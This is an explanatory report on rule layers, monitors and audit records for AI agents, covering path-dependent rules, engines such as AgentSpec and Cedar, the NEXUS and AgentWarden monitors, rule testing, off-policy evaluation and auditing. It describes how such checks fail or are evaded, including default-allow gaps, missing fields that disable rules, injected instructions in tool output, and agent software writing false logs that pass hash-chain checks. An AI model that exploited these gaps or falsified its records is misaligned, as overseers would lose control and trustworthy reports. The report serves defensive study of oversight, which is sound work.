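A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. P is the path so far, and x is the proposed step. Σ is the organisation's state, meaning facts about all its agents, such as which kinds of data each has read. The score is the probability that step x would break rule j.

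Kaptein and colleagues' main example is an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the organisation. Many tasks need one or the other, so an organisation would normally permit both. But an agent that does both may be sending out confidential data, and checking either step alone would not reveal this.

Their rule for this case tracks the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read. If the agent then proposes to send anything outside, the score is that level divided by the top of the scale. Suppose the home-care agency rates patient records 4 out of 5. An email to an outside address scores 0 before the agent has opened a record and 0.8 afterwards. The layer doesn't have to reread the whole path each time, because the rule uses only the highest level so far.

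Because the rule is so simple, it doesn't check what the email contains, so after opening a patient's record the agent would also score 0.8 for emailing a taxi company. The rule also covers only past actions, so the agent gets no warning before it opens the record that doing so will make the rest of its task impossible.

The rules differ in which facts they use:

| Rule | Facts it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
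| The agent must have a documented purpose and owner | Agent | 0 or 1 |
| A high-risk agent needs human approval before acting outside the organisation | Agent, path, proposed step | 0 or 1 |
| Sending data outside is riskier after reading sensitive data | Path, proposed step, organisation's state | 0 to 1 |
| Agents may not carry information across an internal barrier | All four | 0 or 1 |

The barrier rule is for organisations such as banks, where staff who advise on deals must not share what they know with traders. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent, the delegation may break this rule even if both agents act within their own permissions. The layer can detect the breach only if it keeps a record that covers both agents.

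The layer then combines the scores:

v = 1 − (1 − v_1) · (1 − v_2) · … · (1 − v_n)

The rule layer allows the step, pauses for a hint or a human decision, or blocks the step and ends the task, depending on thresholds the organisation sets. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, which is doubtful when several rules react to the same database read. Ten rules that each score 0.05 also give a combined score of 0.40, which might stop a step that no single rule would have stopped.

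Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that small scores build up and that nobody has yet calibrated the scores against real violations. In the one implementation they describe, the scores rate seriousness, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a violation. This matters less because they expect most rules to return only 0 or 1, in which case the formula blocks any step that breaks a rule.

Their paper contains no experiments, and its authors include people from Kyvvu, the company behind that implementation. A test by Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, gives some evidence that the path matters. They wrote 120 sessions for a monitor to check, 95 of which became unsafe only through a combination of steps. When the monitor judged each step separately, it caught none of the 95. When it also tracked the data exposed, the permissions used, earlier unsafe attempts and the running cost,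 it caught all 95 and stopped none of the 25 legitimate sessions. The same team wrote the sessions and the monitor, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the monitor would work on real agents, but the test does show that checking each step separately can miss many unsafe sessions.

### Why a prompt is not a rule, and access control is only part of one

In their framework, Kaptein and colleagues treat an instruction in the prompt as an influence on the agent's path, not as a rule. Telling an agent never to email customer data without approval makes it less likely to propose such an email. But the instruction doesn't produce a score, and nothing stops the email if the agent proposes it anyway. Shang and colleagues' results fit this description, since instructions greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

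Access control does stop actions. It is a rule of the simplest kind:

v(A, P, x, Σ) = 0 if agent A may use this type of step, and 1 otherwise

P and Σ appear on the left but don't affect the answer. An agent with permission to read the database and send email passes both checks, whichever action it takes first. To prevent an agent from doing one after the other using access control alone, the organisation would have to withdraw one of the two permissions, which would also stop every harmless use of that tool.

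A rule can require human approval as a step on the path, but its wording needs care. Kaptein and colleagues' rule for outside actions checks whether the path contains an approval, so one approval early in a task would cover every later email. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a stricter pattern, in which each completed transfer uses up the approval and the next transfer needs a new one.

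### How current rule engines work

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules about agents. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. This one covers payments:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent is about to transfer money, the engine checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it pauses and prompts the user. A rule can also end the task, carry out a preset action, or prompt the language model to reconsider. The last option is the weakest because it returns the decision to the policy that proposed the action.

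Anyone can read this rule, but most of the checking happens in `is_to_family_member`, a separate piece of program code. Someone could loosen the rule by changing that code without touching the rule's text, as with the definition of "eating" in Pac-Man. Another rule lets a household robot pour water only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, so how well it works depends on how accurate the list is.

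Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for its Agent Governance Toolkit, defines rules that each compare one field with one value, such as "if the tool is `execute_code`, deny". The engine checks the rules in order of priority and applies the first match. If the engine fails, it denies the call. But if no rule matches, it allows the call by default, and a condition on a missing field never matches.

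These settings could stop the wound rule from working. Suppose the agency has a rule file for assistant bookings that denies any request where the wound field is "open". If the field is blank, the rule doesn't match and the booking goes through. It would be safer to deny by default and allow the booking only when the field is "closed".

Denying by default doesn't help if a broad rule permits the call first. Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* gives a sample policy file for production use that denies by default. The file blocks two tools by name and sets some limits, but its last rule permits and logs every call that names a tool. The default therefore never applies to tool calls that get past the earlier rules. The toolkit can also enforce a separate list of permitted tools, which would restore the intended effect.

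AWS's service checks calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. It refuses any call that no rule permits, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. Its original rule language, Cedar, considers one request at a time, so it can't express rules about sequences of calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the extension AWS released in August 2026 to support such rules. A sample rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if, within the previous hour, someone approved a sale of the same stock in the same amount.

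Running totals are hard to define because an agent can make several calls at once. In an example from InfoQ, an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three transfers of $2,000 before any has finished. A rule that counts only completed transfers allows all three because the total is still zero, while a rule that counts requests refuses the third.

The extension looks back at most 24 hours and only within one session, so a spending cap applies to each session, not to the whole day. Changing a rule about history also ends the sessions in progress, and new ones start with an empty history. The agency could still edit a rule without retraining anything, but it would have to ask again for approvals that people had already given. According to InfoQ, the formal analysis that Cedar supports also doesn't work on rules about history.

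### How well fixed rules have worked

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions for coding agents. According to their counts for each type of risk, the agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw, so there was nothing to flag. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. They did worst on code that could leak information through side effects such as timing, flagging 3 of 25 programs.

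The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would, and let 58 run because they were harmless. About one interruption in six was therefore unnecessary, even though every instruction came from a set of risky ones. The researchers also wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules would probably catch a smaller share of new risks.

A test with a simulated household robot measured more directly how much rules interfere with legitimate work. Without rules, the robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, which took milliseconds to check, it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%.

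Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. These rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot's hazards. A current model may well do better, since o1 is several generations old, but someone would still have to find the hazards the rules missed.

Some dangers appear only after an action has started. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated robot trials and intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began. Other methods that checked actions beforehand did equally well. But when conditions changed during an action, the robot always carried on unsafely without monitoring, compared with 22.2% of the time with Qin and colleagues' monitor. An agent can't stop an email after sending it, so for many software tools only a check beforehand can prevent harm.

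### Adding a learned risk score

A fixed rule treats every match alike, although deleting one temporary file is less serious than deleting a customer database. NEXUS, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built, combines nine fixed rules and a scan of each call's arguments with a learned risk score. The score comes from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which uses nine facts about the agent's plan, such as its length, its cost and whether any step is irreversible. The monitor applies these tests in order and stops at the first that fits:

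1. Two or more critical violations: block the plan.
2. One critical violation: block the plan if the risk score is at least 0.75, and otherwise ask the user.
3. A high-severity violation: ask the user.
4. A medium-severity violation: send the plan back for revision.
5. A risk score of at least 0.70: ask the user.
6. Anything else: allow the plan.

This order limits the harm a wrong score can do. A score that is too low can turn a block into a question for the user, but it can't let a plan with a critical violation run without that question. When no rule has matched, the score can only add a question.

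Hossain and colleagues compared the parts on 128 synthetic plans. F1 measures detection by combining the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe plans caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Design | F1 for detecting unsafe plans | Correct choice among the four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 0.949 | 36.7% |
| Learned score alone | 0.549 | 19.5% |
| Both | 0.949 | 64.1% |

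The score did not help detect unsafe plans. In 35 cases it changed the response from asking the user to blocking the plan, and every change was correct. This is useful because people who get too many questions may stop reading them. But the plans came from nine templates, and the score was trained on other plans made the same way.

Results on other test sets were weaker. On R-Judge, a public collection of 564 agent records, NEXUS caught seven more unsafe cases than fixed rules alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The learned score does not seem to explain the gain, because NEXUS had an F1 of 0.848 before the team switched on an extra rule, against 0.849 for fixed rules alone. On AgentHarm, a set of 352 harmful and harmless tasks, F1 was 0.591 with or without the score. The harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools, and NEXUS received only the list of tool calls, not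 the user's request.

Hossain and colleagues also wrote 200 harder plans, deliberately avoiding the vocabulary of their rules. NEXUS interrupted 16 of the 35 harmless plans and allowed 6 of the 71 it should have blocked. It chose the right response 43.5% of the time, with a typical delay of 0.2 milliseconds. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, judged the same plans and was right 55.5% of the time, but took about 1.2 seconds per plan.

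*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) gives learning a larger role. Its AgentWarden system uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose which tools to offer the agent for each type of task. For summarising a document, the system cut the list from 15 tools to 4. Fixed limits override the learned choice, so the agent never gets the tools for starting further agents. Fixed rules then check each call, and a small language model trained on 273 examples evaluates most of the calls that pass.

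In a test with 500 tasks, the fixed rules blocked all 70 attempts to run system commands, taking 0.1 milliseconds each. The language model took about 800 milliseconds per call and wrongly blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. Sidik and Rokach blame its training data, in which 95% of the examples belonged to one class.

Sidik and Rokach also tested AgentWarden on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. Over 949 cases, AgentWarden reduced the share of successful attacks only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.7% to 89.7%, and the checks added an average of 340 milliseconds per call. They explain that the hostile text arrives in tool output, whereas AgentWarden checks calls. The small drop in task completion is therefore not much of an achievement, because the system rarely intervened where it was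 needed.

Fixed rules alone cannot tell a serious match from a trivial one, and they miss whatever the people who wrote them did not foresee. The learned score helped NEXUS choose its response, but there is little sign that it caught dangers the rules had missed. Such a score also prevents the people responsible for the rules from reading the reason for a decision. Kaptein and colleagues insist that a rule should always give the same answer for the same facts, so that an auditor can reproduce it. The NEXUS score meets that requirement until someone retrains it, but the clinical lead still could not judge whether 0.75 is the right threshold for a wound.

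It matters more whether the score can override a rule or only add a further check. In one of AWS's sample rules, a transfer must stay under a spending cap, pass an automated check for sensitive information and come from someone outside a blocked group. All three conditions must hold, so an error in the automated check can block a legitimate transfer but can't allow one above the cap. The home-care agency could likewise use a learned score to request a second opinion on a visit that the wound rule allows, but never to approve one that it forbids.

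## How can a rule be tested, and what does it cost in performance?

The home-care agency can test a change to its rules by having a computer check the text of the rules, then applying them to past cases, then running them on live cases without enforcing them, and finally enforcing them for a small share of patients. Measuring how much a rule reduces performance is harder, because nobody sees the results of the actions it blocks.

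### Checking the text of the rules

Some faults in a set of rules can be found without looking at any cases. Two rules may contradict each other, a rule may never apply, or the rules together may leave some patients with no allowed option. Suppose the agency adds two rules to the wound rule, one banning nurse visits after 8 p.m. and one banning hospital referrals without a doctor's note. Three yes-or-no facts now matter, so a program can check all eight combinations. It would find that a patient with an open wound who calls after 8 p.m. without a note has no allowed option.

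Real rules also compare numbers, dates and text, so there are too many combinations to try them all. AWS designed Cedar, the rule language in its service for agents, with this problem in mind. To analyse a set of rules, software translates it into a logical formula and gives it to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The agency could use the solver to look for a request that the rules would allow and in which an assistant treats an open wound alone. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists.

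*Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, reports that this translation is sound and complete, so the analysis misses no violations and raises no false alarms. The designers achieved this by limiting what the language can express. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) built five checks on this translation and proved them correct. They test whether a set of rules denies everything, allows everything, allows all that another set allows, allows exactly what another set allows, or allows nothing that another set allows. A demonstration tool found likely mistakes in three of eight example applications, all published by Cedar's own developers. The median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

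The proofs assume that the solver is correct. They cover a version of the checks written in the proof language Lean, but AWS's production service runs a separate version written in Rust. AWS compares the two every day on random inputs.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example of a harmless-looking edit that changes what rules do. A photo-sharing service lets people view their own photos and any public image files. A developer splits this rule into two permissions and adds a prohibition on viewing private files. The analysis shows that the new version is less permissive, because the prohibition also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. The agency would make the same mistake in Cedar if it permitted trained assistants to treat open wounds but kept a general prohibition on assistants doing so, because a prohibition in Cedar always overrides a permission. The permission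 could cancel the prohibition in the logic of the Pac-Man supervisor.

The same toolkit finds permissions that have no effect, either because another rule covers or overrides them or because their conditions can never be true. It also finds types of action that the rules always deny. These standard checks would miss the evening patient, because the rules allow each of the four options for somebody. The agency would need to write its own query to find patients who are denied all four.

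A formal check also can't show whether the recorded facts are present or correct. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so a missing wound field could disable the wound rule, much as in Microsoft's engine. Cedar can guard against this by checking the rules against a description of the data, if that description matches the agency's real records.

### Replaying past cases

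The solver does not account for how often a situation arises, so to find out how often a rule matters, the agency can apply it to old cases and list the decisions that would change. Suppose 200 of 1,000 past patients had open wounds, and the agency phoned or sent an assistant to 120 of them. The wound rule would have changed those 120 decisions. The clinical lead can read a sample of them to look for cases where the rule is plainly wrong. She should also read some of the cases the rule did not change, since a gap in the rules would only show up there.

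The list is reliable if the records show the facts as they stood at the time. It is less certain what would have happened after each changed decision. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *AGENT-RISK* for coding agents whose tool calls pass through a gate. They replay each recorded task up to the first step where a new gate would act differently. If there is no such step, the recorded result stands. If the new gate would end the task, the organisation decides in advance how to count a stopped task. But if the gate would refuse the call and let the agent try again, the record doesn't contain what the agent would do next.

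Testing even a gate that simply stops the task requires detailed records. In one of their examples, four successive calls have risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new gate that stops any call scoring above 0.94 would end the task at the third call. That helps only if the harm occurred at that call or later, so the log must record when harm occurred as well as whether it did. In their tests, the lowest upper limit on harm that they could guarantee was up to 2.5 times as high when the log lacked this timing.

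Zhao and colleagues could not tell from a log of 7,200 tasks whether either of two gates that allowed retries was acceptable. They then restored the saved state of the tasks that each gate would have blocked, and reran only the remaining steps. They reached the same decisions as live tests, with half as many agent calls. The method assumes that information about the gate doesn't change the agent's behaviour. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, their predictions no longer matched the live results.

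People also react to new rules. In *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) tested minimum-price rules by replaying records of 53 million opportunities to sell advertising space. They assumed that bids would stay the same, so a recorded sale still went through if the bid met the new minimum, and the buyer paid the higher of the old price and the new minimum. They considered only rules that kept or raised the minimum, because a lower one could lead to sales that the records don't contain. In the replay, their best rule raised revenue per opportunity by 47.7%, and by 43.9% in a later period. They still recommended a live test before any launch, because advertisers might bid differently or use up their budgets sooner.

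### Running a rule without enforcing it

The next stage tests the rule on live cases. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that evaluates a new Cedar rule on every request but only records the result. The service counts how often the rule would have changed the decision. For the agency, this could reveal missing data that replay hides. If staff fill in the wound field after the visit, it looks complete in old records but is blank when the allocator runs.

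AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. A zero count could also mean that the rule contains a mistake and never applies, or that the relevant cases are rare. After 1,000 requests without a changed decision, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 0.4%.

The service tests each trial rule against the rules in force but ignores the other trial rules. Suppose the agency tries out two rules at once, a permission for trained assistants to treat open wounds and a ban on assistant visits after 8 p.m. The count for the permission would include evening visits that the ban would block. The trial setting also has the same name as a setting for the whole rule engine. Someone who changed the engine's setting by mistake would stop the service from enforcing any rule, including the wound rule.

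### Limited release

A rule that blocks nothing can't show how coordinators respond to a refusal or how patients fare with the alternative, so the agency has to enforce the rule somewhere to find out. It could assign patients at random to the old or new rules, but both groups would share the same nurses. If the new rules sent more patients to nurses, patients under the old rules would have fewer nurses available and might do worse, which would make the new rules look better than they are.

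Shared advertising budgets cause a similar problem, so Shekhar and Howard propose a *switchback* test, in which the whole market alternates between the old and new rules. The cooling trials similarly switched controllers from day to day. The agency could also compare branches with their own nurses.

A looser rule needs more care than a tighter one at this stage, because it exposes patients to a risk that the agency has so far prohibited. The clinical lead should decide beforehand which patients are eligible and what result would end the trial.

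### The cost of a rule

A rule's cost is the best value attainable without it minus the best value attainable with it. When each case stands alone, this is

cost = E[max Q(s, a) over all actions − max Q(s, a) over allowed actions]

where E is the average over cases. For the patient with the open wound, the cost is 8 − 7 = 1. If a fifth of all patients are affected in the same way, the average cost is 0.2 per case.

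This definition compares the best policy without the rule to the best policy with it, so it leaves out losses that come from how the system applies the rule. Without the rule, the allocator that chooses by probability earns an average of 6.9 for this patient. Masking lowers that to 6.0, replacing a forbidden choice with a nurse visit lowers it to 6.6, and replacing it with a random allowed option lowers it to 5.4. The same rule therefore appears to reduce the average by 0.9, 0.3 or 1.5, depending on the method. A team that looked only at the drop in performance might blame the rule for a loss caused by a poor substitute, or by a policy that needs retraining, like the one that left Pac-Man waiting beside the power pellets.

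The performance losses from several rules don't simply add up. Suppose the patient with the open wound calls after 8 p.m. and has a doctor's note.

| Rules in force | Best remaining option | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Assistant visit | 8 | 0 |
| Wound rule only | Nurse visit | 7 | 1 |
| No nurse visits after 8 p.m. only | Assistant visit | 8 | 0 |
| Both | Hospital referral | 3 | 5 |

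The evening rule causes no performance loss on its own, but it does once the wound rule removes the assistant. The combined loss from two rules can also be smaller than the sum of their separate losses. If another rule required a clinician for every new patient, it would remove the same two options as the wound rule for a new patient with an open wound. Each rule alone would reduce performance by 1, and so would both together, so dropping only one would not improve performance. The agency should therefore calculate the loss from each rule with the other rules in force, and repeat the calculation when those rules change.

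The 1-point loss also depends on a nurse being free. If sending her to this patient leaves another patient with an assistant, and that patient loses 2 points, the total loss from the wound rule is 3 points.

Errors in the learned values carry over into the estimated performance loss. Suppose the reward leaves out infections that appear weeks later, and the true value of an assistant visit is 6. The nurse visit would then be the best option even without the rule, so the true loss would be zero and the rule would prevent a mistake by the allocator. Because the estimated loss can't fall below zero, errors can only overstate the loss from a rule that causes none.

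### Estimating results by reweighting

*Off-policy evaluation* offers a way to use recorded results instead of the allocator's learned values. The usual method gives each record a weight, depending on how much more or less often the new policy would take the recorded action. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, write the estimate as

estimated value = (1/n) · Σ_i [π_new(a_i | s_i) / π_old(a_i | s_i)] · r_i

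Here n is the number of records, and r_i is the reward recorded in case i. Suppose the agency has records of 1,000 patients like the one with the open wound, all from before the wound rule. It wants to know how well the allocator would perform with masking.

| Option | Records | Average reward | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 100 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant visit | 500 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
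| Nurse visit | 300 | 7 | 0.75 / 0.30 = 2.5 | 5.25 |
| Hospital referral | 100 | 3 | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 | 0.75 |

Each nurse visit counts 2.5 times because the masked allocator would make 750 of them instead of 300. The contributions add up to 6.0, which is the right answer, and the agency can calculate it without enforcing the rule. To do so, it must have recorded the probability of each choice at the time.

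The estimate uses only some of the data. A common measure of how much is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each record's weight. Here it is 400, so the estimate is about as precise as one based on 400 cases. It falls further when a few records have very large weights.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of using past records to test new policies for choosing marketing messages at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. If the old system picked evenly among K messages, a new policy that always picks one message per user matches only about one record in K. The uncertainty in the estimated improvement can then be much larger than any plausible improvement, and a carelessly calculated margin of error can make every candidate look significantly better when none is. Lee and colleagues use these estimates to rule out bad candidates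 and choose which others to test live.

### Why loosening a rule is harder to assess

Reweighting works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. Suppose the wound rule has been in force for a year, and the agency has 1,000 new records of similar patients, with 750 nurse visits and 250 referrals. It now considers dropping the rule and going back to the original probabilities. The weight for a nurse visit is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, and the weight for a referral is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. The estimate is

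0.75 · 0.4 · 7 + 0.25 · 0.4 · 3 = 2.4

The true value is 6.9. The formula's estimate is 4.5 too low because the records contain no phone calls or assistant visits, so their contribution (0.10 · 5 + 0.50 · 8) is counted as zero. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the error always equals the expected reward from the untried actions, so more records of the same kind don't reduce it.

Here the error makes dropping the rule look far worse than it is, but it can also make a policy look better than it is. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, so counting an untried action as zero gives it the best possible score. A policy worth −0.7 that takes untried actions 60% of the time can then look as good as one worth −0.1. An average weight well below 1 is a sign of this error. In the agency's case it is 0.4, because 60% of the proposed policy's choices are missing from the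 records.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. The first forbids the untried actions, which amounts to masking them and keeps the wound rule in place. The second fills the gap with a model's predictions. The agency would probably have to base these on assistants' visits to patients with closed wounds, but it wants to know whether open wounds are different. The third considers only policies that rarely take untried actions. This worked particularly well in their experiments, but it would let the agency loosen the rule only slightly.

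Without such assumptions, the records give only a range for the value without the rule. If every reward lies between 0 and 10, that range is 2.4 to 8.4. The current value is 6.0, so dropping the rule could raise it by as much as 2.4 or lower it by as much as 3.6. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) argues that such a range is the correct answer when data are missing in this way, and that analysts shouldn't treat it as a weakness of the method.

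Some comparisons are still possible. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) points out that if two policies take the same untried action in the same cases, the action's unknown value cancels out of the difference between them. The agency could therefore compare two proposals that would send assistants to the same patients and differ only in how they divide the remaining patients between nurses and hospital.

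Tightening a rule is usually easier to assess than loosening one, because the records usually already include the options that remain. An allocator that always took the highest-valued option would be an exception. Before the wound rule, it would have sent an assistant to all 1,000 patients, so its records would contain no nurse visits to similar patients and couldn't be used to estimate the rule's effect. Loosening a rule can also be assessed if the agency kept records from before the rule and patients and staff haven't changed too much since.

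An organisation can prepare for later rule changes when it collects data. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping logs from the most permissive gate that is still safe, since those logs can help assess stricter gates. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) works out how often to take each action during data collection to minimise the error in later estimates. The clinical lead might approve a trial in which trained assistants treat 5% of small open wounds. If the agency later considered raising that share to 50%, each trial visit would have a weight of 10, so a few unusual outcomes could still distort the estimate. But without some such trial, a rule can indefinitely block the evidence needed to test it, as the self-made rules in Liu's experiment did.

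### Does a stable gate make reweighting unnecessary?

Miroshnichenko (2026) claims in *Gated Decoupled Compositional Bandits* that a stable gate removes the need for weights. The gate, which can be a set of rules, a shield or a human approver, must leave allowed actions unchanged and turn each forbidden action into an allowed one. According to the theorem, the executed actions then have the same distribution whatever policy proposed them, so a new policy can learn from old records as if it had produced them itself. This would be useful to regulated organisations, which often have years of records collected under fixed rules.

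The theorem is false as stated. Suppose one policy sends a nurse to 75% of patients with open wounds and refers 25% to hospital, and another does the reverse. Neither ever proposes a forbidden action, so the gate passes everything through and the rates of nurse visits remain 75% and 25%. The proof splits the probability of an executed action into a part where the policy proposed that action and a part where the gate substituted it. The first part accounts for the difference in nurse visits, because it depends on the policy however stable the gate is.

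The appendix adds a stronger condition. For a gate with no randomness, the condition groups all proposals that lead to the same executed action and requires both policies to give each group the same total probability. That total is the probability of the executed action, so the condition assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Miroshnichenko says the condition holds automatically when both policies can propose actions from the same groups, but the two policies in the example can do this and still produce different data. For gates that act partly at random, the appendix adds a similar assumption about the proposals. The condition does hold when the rules allow only one action, because the policy then has no influence on what happens.

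The evidence from holiday-rental pricing doesn't support the theorem either. Miroshnichenko compares the executed prices under the old and new policies with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. He reports a p-value of 0.000 and describes this as a match, but a p-value that low normally means the distributions differ.

The appendix correctly makes a narrower claim, that the average result of a given action for a given kind of patient doesn't depend on how often the old policy chose it. The agency can therefore estimate the value of a nurse visit from 300 records instead of 750, though less precisely. This requires the records to include every fact about the patient that affected both the choice and the result.

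It also requires the learner to analyse different kinds of patient separately, or to have a model that accounts correctly for their differences. Suppose a nurse visit is worth 9 for a mild wound and 5 for a severe one, and the two are equally common, so the true average is 7. If the old policy sent nurses to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, the simple average over its nurse visits would be 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 9 = 5.8. Weighting each visit by the inverse of its probability under the old policy restores the average to 7. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, show that without a correct model of outcomes, such weights are essential for removing this distortion.

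Even if corrected, the theorem would not help the agency assess a new wound rule, because it assumes that the gate stays the same. Miroshnichenko leaves gates that change over time to future work.

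## What can an auditor check, and what stays hidden?

With good records, an auditor can check which rules applied to a decision, whether the system obeyed them and whether they changed the outcome. The records don't show whether the facts in them are true, whether the list of options was complete, or why the policy prefers different allowed options for different people.

### What one decision record should hold

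The table shows a full record for the patient with the open wound. It assumes that the allocator always takes the highest-valued option.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, with the author and time of each | Wound open, entered by a nurse at 9:10 | What information the rule layer used |
| Candidates | Phone call, assistant visit, nurse visit, hospital referral | Which options the software considered |
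| Rule version | Wound rule, version 3 | Whether the rule was in force |
| Rules that fired | The wound rule removed the phone call and the assistant visit | Why those options were unavailable |
| Allowed set | Nurse visit, hospital referral | How much choice the allocator had |
| Allocator version and first preference | Version 41, assistant visit | Whether the rule changed the outcome |
| Executed action | Nurse visit | Whether the action was allowed |

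The rule changed the outcome here because the option the allocator ranked first was outside the allowed set. If the allocator had ranked a nurse visit first, the rule would still have fired but made no difference. A count of how often a rule fires therefore overstates how often it changes the outcome.

When the rule layer replaces a forbidden choice after the allocator has made it, the software can easily record what the allocator first preferred. A mask removes forbidden options before the allocator chooses, so the software has to run the allocator a second time without the mask to find that preference. The result means little if the allocator was trained with the mask on.

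*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, points out that an ordinary log of executed actions doesn't show why each action went ahead. A rule may have permitted it, no rule may have covered it, a person may have approved it, or the enforcement may have failed.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a fact the record never contains, nobody can tell from the record whether the system complied, however many other events it includes.

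They also recommend recording refused attempts. Suppose a coordinator tries to book an assistant, gets a refusal, changes the wound field from "open" to "closed" and tries again. The final booking looks lawful on its own, and an auditor can spot the problem only by seeing the refused attempt and the field's old value. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that records never be overwritten and that each correction be added as a new record that refers to the old one.

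*Brain API* (2026) describes a layer that filters and ranks options for software agents. To test how much a fuller record adds, it compared full records of ten software deployment decisions with an ordinary log that stores one proposal and one verdict for each.

| Audit question | Full record | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
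| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an alternative that met the rules available? | Yes | No |
| Can someone work out the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

The result follows almost directly from what each record stores, and no auditors took part. For the last question, the researchers reconstructed each decision by taking the highest-ranked option that its record marked as having passed the rules. This worked for all ten decisions, but it would also have worked if the software had applied a rule wrongly and recorded the wrong result. An auditor would need the original facts and the text of the rule to catch that error, but the prototype's records had no snapshot of the situation at the time.

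### Checking a claim about every decision

An agency will want to make claims about all its decisions, such as "a clinician sees every open wound". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies four things: the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and how the evidence will lead to a verdict.

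The agency might rewrite its claim as "every visit in March to a patient whose file listed an open wound met version 3 of the wound rule". This is narrower than the original claim because it leaves out patients whose open wounds were missing from their files. An auditor could check the new claim against the rule layer's log and the payroll department's list of visits, which staff create by checking in at the patient's door.

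Zhao allows three verdicts. One proven violation *contradicts* the claim. The evidence *supports* the claim only if it shows that the records include every relevant visit and that each visit complied. In all other cases the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the missing record.

Suppose the layer's log shows 412 visits, all lawful, but payroll lists 415. A coordinator may have booked the other three by phone. If payroll shows that an assistant made one of them alone, the claim is false. If payroll doesn't record the type of staff, the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true. The layer's log alone wouldn't have revealed a problem in either case.

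Zhao proves more generally that no sound method can support such a claim if all the records come from the people and software under audit, because an unrecorded violation would leave the same records as no violation. Digital signatures don't help, since they protect only the entries that someone wrote. The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate, so the agency would have to check its payroll list.

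### How well do people read these records?

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested people and language models as auditors by giving them records of coding agents at work, written by the software that ran the agents. With these records, three language models identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code.

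The readers were much worse at noticing that a record was false. To test this, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one item in each copy.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |

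Dai and colleagues also tested a *hash chain*, a series of codes that reveals later edits to a log. They made one agent's software write false records in 28 runs, and the hash chain passed its check every time because nobody had edited the records after they were written.

Comparing the agent's log with an independent one worked far better. The researchers kept a second log, outside the agent's software, of the messages between each agent and its language model, then had a program compare the two. On one new set of runs, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. For the agency, this suggests having software check the rule layer's log against payroll every day, instead of asking an auditor to read the log closely.

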